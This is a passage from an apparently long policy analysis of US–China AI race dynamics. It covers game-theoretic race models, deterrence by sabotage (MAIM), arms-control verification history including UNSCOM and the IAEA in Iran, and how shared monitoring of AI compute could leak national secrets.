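A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

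Abandoning all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score. That can be enough to win the race when µ is small, but it is seldom enough to beat a more capable team when µ is large.

The paper then calculates the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. The results for two teams are as follows, with safety levels capped at 1.

| What the teams know | Safety level |
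|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | µ ÷ 2e |
| Only their own capability | own capability ÷ (1 + e) |
| Both capabilities | the leader's is the gap between them ÷ e |

When both capabilities are known, the leader is as safe as it can be without tempting the laggard to overtake. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the gap is 0.3, so the leader's safety level is 0.6. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it a payoff of just under 0.3. If it stays behind, it gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the laggard would do better by overtaking. A narrower gap therefore forces the leader to be less safe.

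Now take two very hostile states, with e = 1 and µ = 2. Monitoring that reveals each side's capability to the other changes the risk of disaster like this:

| Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.5 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 60% | 90% |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | | 33% | 42% |

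Disclosure removes the danger when the states are far apart in progress and makes it much worse when they are close. On average, it increases the danger in this example.

If neither state knew even its own capability, both would choose full safety and the risk would be zero. Cutting safety by 0.1 would raise a state's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But the state would already win half the time, and a tenth of those wins would now end in disaster, which cancels the gain. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers in 2013 were close to this position, because the developers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

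The paper's abstract states that danger increases as teams learn more, but its formulas allow an exception when rivals are less hostile. With hostility e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the average risk is 56% if each state knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's. A state takes risks when it is weak if it doesn't know its rival's capability, and when the race is close if it does. Whether disclosure helps or harms depends on which of these situations causes more of the danger.

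### What if the better team can lose?

In that model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but added luck. With two states, the chance that one of them wins is:

exp(m × own score) ÷ [exp(m × own score) + exp(m × rival's score)]

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a small lead results in victory. A side with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 10 and almost always at m = 100. Decisiveness is low early in a field's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear.

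A less decisive race is usually safer, because cutting corners gains a state little when luck decides the result. With e = 1, the payoffs imply that two states that know they are equally capable will each choose a safety level of 2 ÷ m, up to the maximum of 1. Their risk of disaster is zero at m = 2, 60% at m = 5 and 80% at m = 10. If one state leads by 1 and both know it, the risk at m = 10 is about 18%.

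Emery-Xu and colleagues found that knowing each other's capabilities makes both states safer when decisiveness (m) is low, but that they can be safer knowing only their own when it is high. With enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, the switch comes at m = 6. Above that point, knowing the rival's capabilities may add little risk, since the 2013 formulas, which describe a perfectly decisive race, give a risk of about 49.5% whether or not the states know each other's capabilities.

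Nobody knows the value of m for AI. The paper suggests judging it from how confident researchers are about the path ahead. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the US government could forecast quite accurately how long a bomb would take, and it spent heavily on the race.

The paper also sorts four historical races by what each side knew and how far apart the two sides were:

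| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities hidden | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | The missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Capabilities known | The space race: high risk | The Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race is supposed to show the danger of secrecy, but the American build-up continued even after the United States learned how few missiles the Soviets had. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. In 1961, it learned that the Soviets had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40, yet it went on to have more than 1,000 by 1965. The missile race is one of four chosen examples, which illustrate the theory but can't test it.

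Even in the reassuring cases, mainly the leader becomes more careful when a wide gap becomes known. In a perfectly decisive race with e = 1, the laggard takes no precautions however far behind it is. This does no harm in a model where only the winner switches on its AI, but real rivals would both test and use their systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the result too, the risk rose in all three information cases.

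Other models give different results for laggards. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard doesn't use a risky technology before catching up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap makes a race riskier when the rivals are very hostile. Revealing a wide gap to a bitter rival might then be a mistake.

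### People in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put 338 people recruited online into two-player races. Each person played the role of a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more money immediately, but it increased the chance of losing everything after winning or tying. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and the winner got a large prize. Players could see their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk.

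The researchers found no significant difference in how safely people behaved when the maximum risk was 90% compared with 60%, although they had predicted safer behavior at 90%. People's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

The other findings came from looking through the data afterwards. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. For a player who had just played safe in a level race, the odds of choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the rival's last choice had been unsafe rather than safe. Being ahead seemed to make players more careful, but the effect was only just significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

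This is some evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness when they can see it. It doesn't show that hiding the rival's position would have made them safer, because every player could see the other's position. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster in the race models hurts everyone. A direct test would hide the rival's progress from half of the pairs and preferably use players with government experience.

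War games come closer to real decisions but are harder to interpret. In the game Intelligence Rising, players explore possible AI futures and can try almost anything. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the people who run it have swung between optimism and pessimism about the outcome, and have mostly been struck by the uncertainty. Because so much happens at once, such a game can't isolate the effect of knowing a rival's progress.

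### When both sides would want a warning

In the race models, a state that learns something about its rival can respond only by changing its own level of safety. Information is more useful if states can make promises that depend on each other's behaviour. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that, when the risk of disaster is high enough relative to profits, want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out for the other to quit first. Better detection should help, because a firm could stop without fearing that its rival was secretly continuing.

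*The IAEA Solution* analyses a different kind of deal, in which the side that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal can hold without an outside enforcer, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only for certain sizes of gap between the two sides.

Daley proposes a less ambitious arrangement that he calls reciprocal warning. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computing and let monitors follow it, but neither would have to stop. Each would give up some secrecy in exchange for a smaller chance of a dangerous surprise.

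He thinks this could suit both governments if they expect AI development to continue and neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. An emergency effort to catch up after a surprise must also harm each side more than secrecy benefits it. For instance, suppose surprises do each side 10 units of harm and reliable warning would cut this to 2. If giving up secrecy does 3 units of harm, each side gains 5 by joining.

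But suppose the leader thinks that a secret training run would give it a 10% chance of a permanent monopoly worth 200. Secrecy is now worth another 20, so the leader refuses to join. The laggard would still like the warning. Daley accepts that monitoring can't create a shared interest in restraint. His proposal is based on the assumption that the two sides have this interest, but he doesn't claim that they have it today.

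Trump's refusal to share while America is ahead sounds like the position of this second leader, though a lead of a year or so might not last. Uncertainty might help, because a government that isn't sure it will stay ahead has a reason to insure itself, just as people buy fire insurance before they know whose house will burn. If the monitoring shows that one side has a commanding lead, that side may no longer want the agreement.

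Governments can change their beliefs about whether a lead in AI would last. RAND researchers argue that in plausible intermediate scenarios, a country that is slower to develop advanced AI could pull ahead later if it is better at withstanding and managing AI risks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, partly to deter AI-fuelled conflict. A government that thought it could survive coming second would have less reason to race and more to gain from a modest warning agreement.

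### When visible progress invites sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the opposite belief, that the first state to control superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) could dominate the rest. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that bids aggressively for such a monopoly, first by covert means or cyber-attacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

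Being watched is supposed to make everyone safer by discouraging states from racing. A government has little reason to make a bid for dominance if it knows its rival will see the attempt and wreck it. This deterrence requires each state to be able to detect its rival's project and sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become hard to disrupt by stealth or hacking, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

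The most detailed reply, the AI Frontiers guest commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that the United States and China can't see each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Chips and data centres are visible, but a better algorithm may matter as much, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Development may also be spread over many sites, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can confirm it.

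If China stockpiled chips for a nationwide cloud service, American analysts might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and recommend an attack. They might also miss a real breakthrough. A government that fears its rival will make such mistakes may also strike first, because it expects to be attacked as soon as its rival thinks it is close to building superintelligence.

*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that the limits a state mustn't cross are unclear and hard to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could prevent progress. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, responds to critics at RAND who call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". It argues that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage can be a proportionate defence. This may be a fair moral point, but it doesn't help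 an analyst determine what a stockpile of chips is for.

The objection about poor visibility is partly an argument for shared monitoring. An inspector at the Chinese data centre could perhaps confirm that it was running a cloud service and prevent a pointless attack, but better monitoring can't reassure a rival whose fears are justified.

Suppose a government would lose 100 if a rival gained a monopoly and 30 if it launched an attack that reliably prevented one. It attacks if it puts the chance of a monopoly above 30%. With poor information it puts the chance at 20%, so it waits. Good monitoring would move this estimate either down to 5% or up to 60%. The two estimates must average 20%, so the higher one comes up about 27% of the time, and in those cases the government attacks.

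Better information has therefore raised the chance of an attack from zero to 27%. If the government had started at 40%, it would have attacked without any monitoring, and the same system would have cut the chance from 100% to about 64%. So monitoring makes an attack less likely when a government is already frightened enough to fight, but may make one more likely when it isn't. The calculation leaves out deterrence, which is central to the case for MAIM. A rival might never start the project if it expects to be seen.

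### What the answer depends on

If monitors reported a Chinese training run that could overtake the best American models, the news would change little as long as Washington thought it was years ahead. But if Washington thought the race was close, it would be tempted to skip safety tests on its own next model. This is the danger that the race models show most clearly, and it grows as small leads become more decisive.

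How long the lead would last matters even more. If Washington expected to catch up within a year, it could accept being second and use the warning to prepare its defences. If it expected China's lead to be permanent, it would see waiting as giving in to China.

The report also has to come early. With three months' notice, the two governments could talk, perhaps over the planned incident channel, and Washington could ask for an inspection or threaten trade penalties. Two days' notice would leave Washington little choice but to accept the result or attack. Early warning isn't much use if the governments haven't agreed on any response between those extremes.

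Knowing about a rival's progress seems most likely to make both sides safer when neither expects the race to have a permanent winner, the warning comes months ahead, and there are peaceful ways to respond. Better monitoring can provide the early warning, but it does much less to create the other two conditions. In a close race, it may also increase the pressure to cut corners on safety.

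## What sensitive national information could shared infrastructure expose?

A government that lets its rival watch for dangerous AI projects can't control everything the rival notices. An inspector who comes to count chips in a data centre also sees its locks, its power supply and perhaps a locked room that the army uses. In arms control, collateral information is what a monitor learns beyond the fact it came to check. American analysts were already worrying about it in 1951. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a CIA report from that year that tried to work out whether the United States or the Soviet Union would gain more "collateral" information from inspecting the other.

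### What could leak

A state can reveal sensitive information before monitoring begins if it has to explain its facilities or power grid to its partners. Monitoring a data centre exposes different information.

| What the partners do | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|
| Connect a shared cluster to a national facility | The layout of its networks, its spare power and its security equipment |
| Model an AI attack on power, telephone or water systems | Which parts are old or unprotected, and which failures would spread |
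| Count the chips in a data centre | How many chips the state has, of what type, and how vulnerable they are |
| Check what the chips are doing | Bottlenecks, and which sites work for the army or intelligence services |
| Follow a large training run | How a leading laboratory organises its work |

Bucknall and colleagues point out that inspectors who certify how much computing power a site has could also learn what security systems protect it. Daley adds that inspectors could find out how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power. This would matter in a crisis, when a government might want to move every available chip to one military project. A rival that knew the main bottleneck, such as a single network hub, would also know what to sabotage.

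A state may be more anxious to hide a weakness than a strength. If it has far fewer working chips than its rival believes, an accurate count could encourage the rival to press its advantage. Questions and answers in weapons-related tests can also reveal secrets.

Some of this information is already public, since large data centres are visible from space and companies often announce their size. Monitoring is a risk only to the extent that it adds to what a rival already knows. It may add very little about the size of a commercial site and a great deal about the security of a military one.

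### What a rival can work out over time

Facts that a rival can infer from a series of harmless-looking reports are harder for a government to protect than a document it can choose to withhold, such as a network diagram.

A state can sometimes work out a rival's sensitive information by subtraction. If the United States and China were the only members of a shared cluster and its operator published total use, each could subtract its own use to learn the other's. Or suppose a state reports only its national total of working AI chips, and the total falls from 100,000 one month to 82,000 the next, when satellite pictures show that one site has lost power. A rival could guess that the site holds about 18,000 chips.

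Regular reports can also reveal a laboratory's schedule. Suppose a laboratory with 10,000 H100s reports each week what share of them is in use. The share is usually 40%, but it rises to 95% for 12 weeks and then falls back. The extra use is about 11 million chip-hours. At the training speed assumed earlier, this is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly four-fifths of the estimate for GPT-4. The rival then knows the approximate size of a training run and when it ended. If the laboratory released its last two models ten weeks after similar peaks, the rival can also guess when to expect the next one.

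Daley warns that a rival could combine such reports with power use, satellite images, hiring, publications and chip deliveries. Patterns of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. Making each report less precise gives only limited protection, because a rival can average many reports. If weekly figures for a steady stock of chips each have an independent random error of about 10%, the average of 25 has an error of about 2%.

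The rival can also keep the data and analyse it again in five years with better AI. So a government has to consider what its reports might reveal to future systems, which is close to guesswork.

### Can simulated networks replace real ones?

Partners who want to study AI cyber-attacks could invent a power grid to avoid exposing a real one. Power engineers already do this for other research. Many test their methods on a standard model with 118 junctions, which roughly represents part of the American Midwest's grid in 1962. Engineers at Texas A&M University have also built a fictional grid of 2,000 junctions on the map of Texas, which resembles a real grid statistically but contains no confidential data.

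Testers can answer many questions about an AI model using an invented network. For example, they can find out whether the model can get from one stolen password to control of a pump, and whether it does so more often than last year's model. Both countries can inspect the whole network because neither depends on it.

A generic simulation is much less useful for questions about a particular country, such as how many people would lose their water supply and for how long. The answer depends on how that country's pumps, power lines and telephone exchanges rely on each other. A simulation accurate enough to answer such questions would have to include those details, and a rival could use it to practise attacks. It would need as much protection as the plans of the real network.

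Simulations also leave out people. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but crews restored it within hours by going to the substations and working the switches by hand. A simulated grid without repair crews would have made the attack look much worse than it was. A simulation may also understate the danger by leaving out the forgotten machines and old passwords that make real networks easy to enter. Because these errors run in opposite directions, testers can't correct the result by a fixed amount.

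Each country could instead run an agreed test on a private copy of its own network and report only a general result. This protects the details, but the other country has to trust the result.

### When does inspection make a deal impossible?

Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though a deal could save both sides money, because inspections that show whether a state is complying can also help the other side win a fight. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is not enough, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect.

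Their model has two states. A does the monitoring and B might arm. In each period:

1. A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing, or takes a costly action such as war, limited strikes or a military build-up of its own.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to try to arm. An attempt costs money and may fail.
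4. If B succeeds, everyone finds out. If it fails, A may still detect the attempt, and is more likely to if B is open.

A deal between rival states requires monitoring that catches enough attempts at cheating to deter the monitored state, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the deal.

An example with invented numbers shows how these can conflict. Suppose A and B are in a dispute over something worth 150. Without a deal, they fight or race, which leaves A with 90 and B with 40 and wastes the other 20. If B armed successfully, its position would be worth 140. Each attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 2 and succeeds one time in ten.

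An attempt is therefore worth 0.1 × (140 − 40) − 2 = 8 to B. To deter it, A can offer B at most the 20 that the deal saves, and withdraw this if it learns of an attempt. Let p be the share of failed attempts that monitors catch. A then learns of an attempt with probability 0.1 + 0.9p, so the deal deters B if:

(0.1 + 0.9p) × 20 ≥ 8

This means that p must be at least one-third. (The calculation ignores a small discount for delay.)

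Either side could also break the deal openly. B could expel the inspectors and try to arm, which is worth 0.1 × 140 + 0.9 × 40 − 2 = 48. A could attack using what the inspectors had learned. The deal must give each side at least as much as it would get by breaking it, so these two alternatives can't be worth more than 150 in total. That limits the value of A's attack to 102. It was worth 90 before the inspections, so what A learns from them must not add more than 12.

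The table assumes that A's advantage grows in proportion to p, and that B loses whatever A gains.

| Gain to A in a fight from perfect monitoring | Least monitoring that deters B | Most monitoring that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 100% | Yes |
| 20 | 38% | 60% | Yes |
| 40 | 43% | 30% | No |

In the last row, anything below 43% tempts B to cheat and anything above 30% tempts A to attack. No compromise between the two governments would help, even though a deal would save them 20. (The minimum rises slightly down the table because a stronger A demands more of the stakes, which leaves B with less to lose by cheating.)

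In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections gave A no advantage. This holds even when B could arm quickly and A would be slow to respond, because perfect monitoring would leave A no worse prepared than without a deal. The result depends on monitors never raising false alarms. Coe and Vaynman think a few false alarms wouldn't change much, but a deal becomes harder to sustain as they grow more common, since an honest state might still be punished. This would be a serious problem on a shared cluster where most warnings are false.

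For AI, A's costly action might be to sabotage a data centre or start its own crash programme. Nobody can put reliable numbers on these, but a government can still use the model to assess a proposed inspection. It should compare how much cheating the inspection would catch with how much it would help an attacker.

### Warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers during the Cold War, and the United States and Iraq after 1990. They chose the cases to cover different periods, weapons and kinds of state. Their best evidence is what officials said privately to each other about inspections, since talks can fail for many reasons.

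In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, and spies and newspapers could tell when a country was building one, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft production was harder to monitor because a factory could switch from civilian to military models. Inspections could have worked, as the Allies had shown in Germany after the First World War. But British officials didn't want anyone to discover how low their stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". They feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

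In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. American officials also had doubts, because inspecting the parts of a missile that carry the warhead might reveal sensitive facts about American designs, according to archival evidence that Coe and Vaynman collected. The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited launchers instead of the missiles themselves, and each side could count the other's launchers by satellite without sending inspectors.

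Satellites couldn't reliably track the small, mobile missiles that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned. The United States at first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that this would give Soviet inspectors the same access to American sites, including commercial factories. The final treaty allowed permanent inspectors at only one factory on each side. At the Soviet factory, a sensor checked departing missiles without revealing their full design.

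The Soviet Union had also changed its mind about the danger of inspections. At a Politburo meeting in 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leaders overruled him because they had decided that inspections would mostly embarrass the army. Some of the information that a ministry calls a national secret may be information it is hiding from its own government.

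### How inspectors became useful to spies in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a special commission, UNSCOM, to make sure Iraq gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors, which the United States took as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. The United States invaded in 2003 and did not find any.

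Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, was protecting himself when Iraq blocked inspectors' visits. Washington was secretly helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the sites that inspectors most needed to see were also vital to his personal security. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and managing his bodyguards. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether giving way to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq blocked were to sites like these.

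He had good reason to worry, because American intelligence did use the inspections. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that US officials acknowledged in January 1999 that they had received information about Iraq from the UN inspectors. They described it as a by-product of the search for weapons and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. According to the Arms Control Association, citing the Washington Post, the United States intercepted Iraqi communications, gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts that concerned weapons, and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard its weapons and its regime.

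A more serious report followed in March, when Gellman (1999) wrote that for three years the United States had placed agents and spying equipment in UN teams without UNSCOM's knowledge. UNSCOM needed equipment to send pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to its headquarters in Baghdad. The American technicians who installed this equipment in 1996 hid antennas in it that picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. This account came from unnamed officials and classified documents. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman says everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM but refuses to discuss whether UNSCOM knew.

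Former inspectors told the Los Angeles Times (*Spies’ Role Debated in U.N. Inspections of Iraq*, 2002) that undercover American agents working with the UN teams had planted another device, a "black box", in Baghdad in 1998 to listen to Saddam's telephone calls, among other things. It hid the recordings in ordinary UN data and sent them by satellite to the US National Security Agency.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. I think this goes too far, because the United States wanted Saddam gone for reasons besides his weapons, and Iraq hoped to rebuild its programmes later. But the case is strong evidence that a state that isn't hiding weapons may still refuse inspectors, and that its rival may misread the refusal.

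The UNSCOM case also weakens the hope that a neutral body could solve the problem by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state was complying. UNSCOM relied on member states for equipment and experts, and one of them apparently used both to spy on Iraq. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on American and Chinese specialists too, and would have to install instruments inside data centres.

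### Where do AI data centres fit?

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference with two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how a state develops and deploys it, and how quickly the state can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology is risky because many other secrets tend to be near it.

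| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects for a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals with few or no inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: deals with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970: the "dead zone" |

As satellites became more capable, it became harder to verify that they were harmless without exposing sensitive information about them. In the late 1970s, the superpowers tried to ban weapons that destroy satellites. By then, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove the Shuttle was harmless. By 1984, the Reagan administration was arguing that inspections close enough to settle such questions could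 reveal too much about American satellites.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear plants are few and mostly separate from other military activity, so inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why so many states accept nuclear inspections.

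Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 weapons technologies and found five cases in the dead zone. The only real agreement there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing system of inspections. The pattern is striking, but they scored both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. Their evidence also overlaps with Coe and Vaynman's, and the two studies don't always agree on causes. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the success of SALT I partly to better satellites and partly to a change in the missiles. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets.

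Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and think efforts to control it will face insurmountable problems. Civilian and military AI data centres are hard to tell apart because the same chips can do either kind of work, and switching takes only new software.

It is less clear how integrated AI is with the rest of the economy, because AI software is spreading everywhere but only a few places can train the largest models. Daley puts large training clusters between missile silos, which are big and fixed, and biotechnology, where the same tank can produce beer or a biological weapon. A commercial data centre that rents computing to banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies is close to the biotechnology end. If rivals built a cluster only for safety research, away from other sites, it would hold far fewer unrelated secrets. It would be more like a nuclear plant, where civilian and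 military uses are hard to tell apart but states can tolerate inspection.

The risk of exposure also depends on what the partners try to check. Inspectors can find out whether a data centre has trained a very large model without knowing whether the model is for military use. Vaynman and Volpe's two scales are therefore a stronger argument against a ban on military AI than against a rule that states must declare large training runs. AI wasn't one of the 24 technologies they scored, so their conclusion about it is a forecast based on other cases.

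### How doubt and secrecy feed each other

Daley thinks these problems make each other worse in what he calls a feedback loop. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see. The monitors then know less, so politicians in the other country ask how they can be sure nobody is cheating. They demand more access, which revives the fear of spying.

Doubt about whether cheating could be detected can be real and still be politically convenient. During the nuclear test ban debates, scientists knew that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, but nobody was sure how well this would work. Opponents of a ban made the most favourable assumptions for a cheat and argued that any remaining risk was too great. Supporters pointed to how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep the test secret. There would be plenty of similar arguments over an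 AI agreement, for instance about whether a state could split a forbidden training run among several companies.

An AI system that is good at spotting a hidden training run may also be good at working out a laboratory's schedule from the same data. In the numerical example above, if new analysis doubled the military value of what inspectors learn, from 20 to 40, without helping them catch more cheating, a deal that had been possible would become impossible. If the analysis improved detection just as much, the deal could still be possible. As Daley warns, a technically stronger monitor can therefore reduce the range of possible deals, though it won't necessarily do so.

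Iran's 2015 nuclear deal gave inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, close access to reactors and enrichment plants but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman think a trade-off between checking compliance and protecting military security explains this gap, since visits to the bases could have given the United States targets for a later attack.

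In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its obligations the day before the Israeli attack began. Iranian officials accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext, and Iranian state media alleged that the agency had passed the names of nuclear scientists to Israel, which later killed some of them. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, replied that nobody could believe an IAEA report had caused the war, and that its findings were not new. The allegation about the scientists remains unproven. Iran had an obvious motive for making it, and Israel had other sources, including the Iranian nuclear archive it stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018.

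In July 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency because it suspected inspectors of spying, though no one established whether they had leaked anything. The inspectors could then no longer confirm where Iran's enriched uranium was. In response, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran let the inspectors back in and account for the uranium. The two sides failed to agree, and UN sanctions returned in September.

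## Can a shared system show compliance without revealing secrets?

Iran had suspicions about what the inspectors at its nuclear sites had told other governments, but no way to check them. Daley wants the designers of an AI agreement to deal with this problem in advance through a requirement he calls filterability. It requires that evidence of a state's compliance be separable from everything else a monitor could learn, and that the inspected state be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed.

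*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) uses the term "demonstrable control" for limits on a monitor's access to secrets that both sides can verify. Vaynman gives the example of a human inspector. The host can decide where she goes and for how long, but can't stop her turning her head and can't tell what she remembers, even after taking her notes. A fixed camera is easier to accept because both sides can know where it points and how sharp its pictures are.

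The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would show one party that the other is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. Daley is more cautious and says it remains conjecture whether anyone can do this for the largest AI clusters when the adversary is a state.

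Even a system that answers only yes or no can leak secrets. Suppose a partner can ask whether a laboratory's largest training job exceeded X FLOP, choosing a new X each time. If the true figure lies between 0 and 10²⁶, each answer can halve the range. After seven questions, the partner can know the size of the job to within 8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 4% of the compute used to train GPT-4. If the treaty fixed X at 10²⁵, repeated questions would reveal only whether the job exceeded that threshold.

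Daley wants the monitoring body to test for leaks from repeated questions, and for leaks that appear only when someone combines the answers with other data. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that demonstrates a way to measure and reduce leakage in six bounded verification tasks. Roughly, one can measure a leak by asking an analyst to guess a secret before and after she sees the output. If she picks the right laboratory out of four 25% of the time beforehand and 40% afterwards, the output has leaked information. Daley doesn't think success on six tasks shows that a whole monitoring system would protect secrets from a state, which could combine all the outputs with satellite pictures and intercepted messages that no agreement controls.

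### A separate site

The least technical way to protect secrets is to put the shared machines at a site that holds none. The partners could build a new one away from military bases and national computing centres, with its own network and staff, so that inspectors there would see only the shared project.

A small site also makes some promises easy to check. One example is a promise to keep each training job under 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. In 30 days, 1,000 H100s at full theoretical speed can do 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or about twice that with 8-bit numbers, so no job there could pass the limit in a month, whatever program it ran. Counting the chips would be nearly enough to check the promise, but the partners would also have to stop users from saving a half-trained model and continuing to train it later or elsewhere.

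Everyone has to trust whoever hosts a shared site. A neutral country might give in to pressure from one of the partners, and if one partner hosts the site, the other has to trust it with everything in the building. The partners could instead build two matching sites, one in each country, so that if one country seized the site on its territory, the other could do the same. The International Space Station works a little like this. The Russian part provides most of the propulsion and the American part most of the electricity, which gives both sides a reason to keep the whole station running.

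A separate site needs no new technology, but its staff can learn secrets from how researchers use it. They can see how often each country's researchers run jobs, how large the jobs are and what goes wrong with them. The site also does not monitor national data centres, which an agreement about large training runs would have to cover because neither country is going to move its AI industry to a neutral campus.

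### A secretariat that receives only agreed records

For national data centres, Daley imagines a technical secretariat that the United States and China govern together. National law would oblige laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The secretariat would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with chip inventories. If the two didn't match, the secretariat could request managed access, a visit in which the host controls much of what the inspectors see.

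A shared verification system would be unusual for two rivals. *Who Watches?*, a study of 31 arms control agreements, found that the parties inspected each other directly in 58 of the 61 verification mechanisms in two-party agreements. In agreements with more members, they did so in only 53% of mechanisms, and a treaty body or an existing outside organisation handled the rest. SALT I created a joint US-Soviet commission, but it discussed complaints and did not carry out inspections. The study recommends starting with bilateral government oversight of laboratories while preparing for an international inspectorate.

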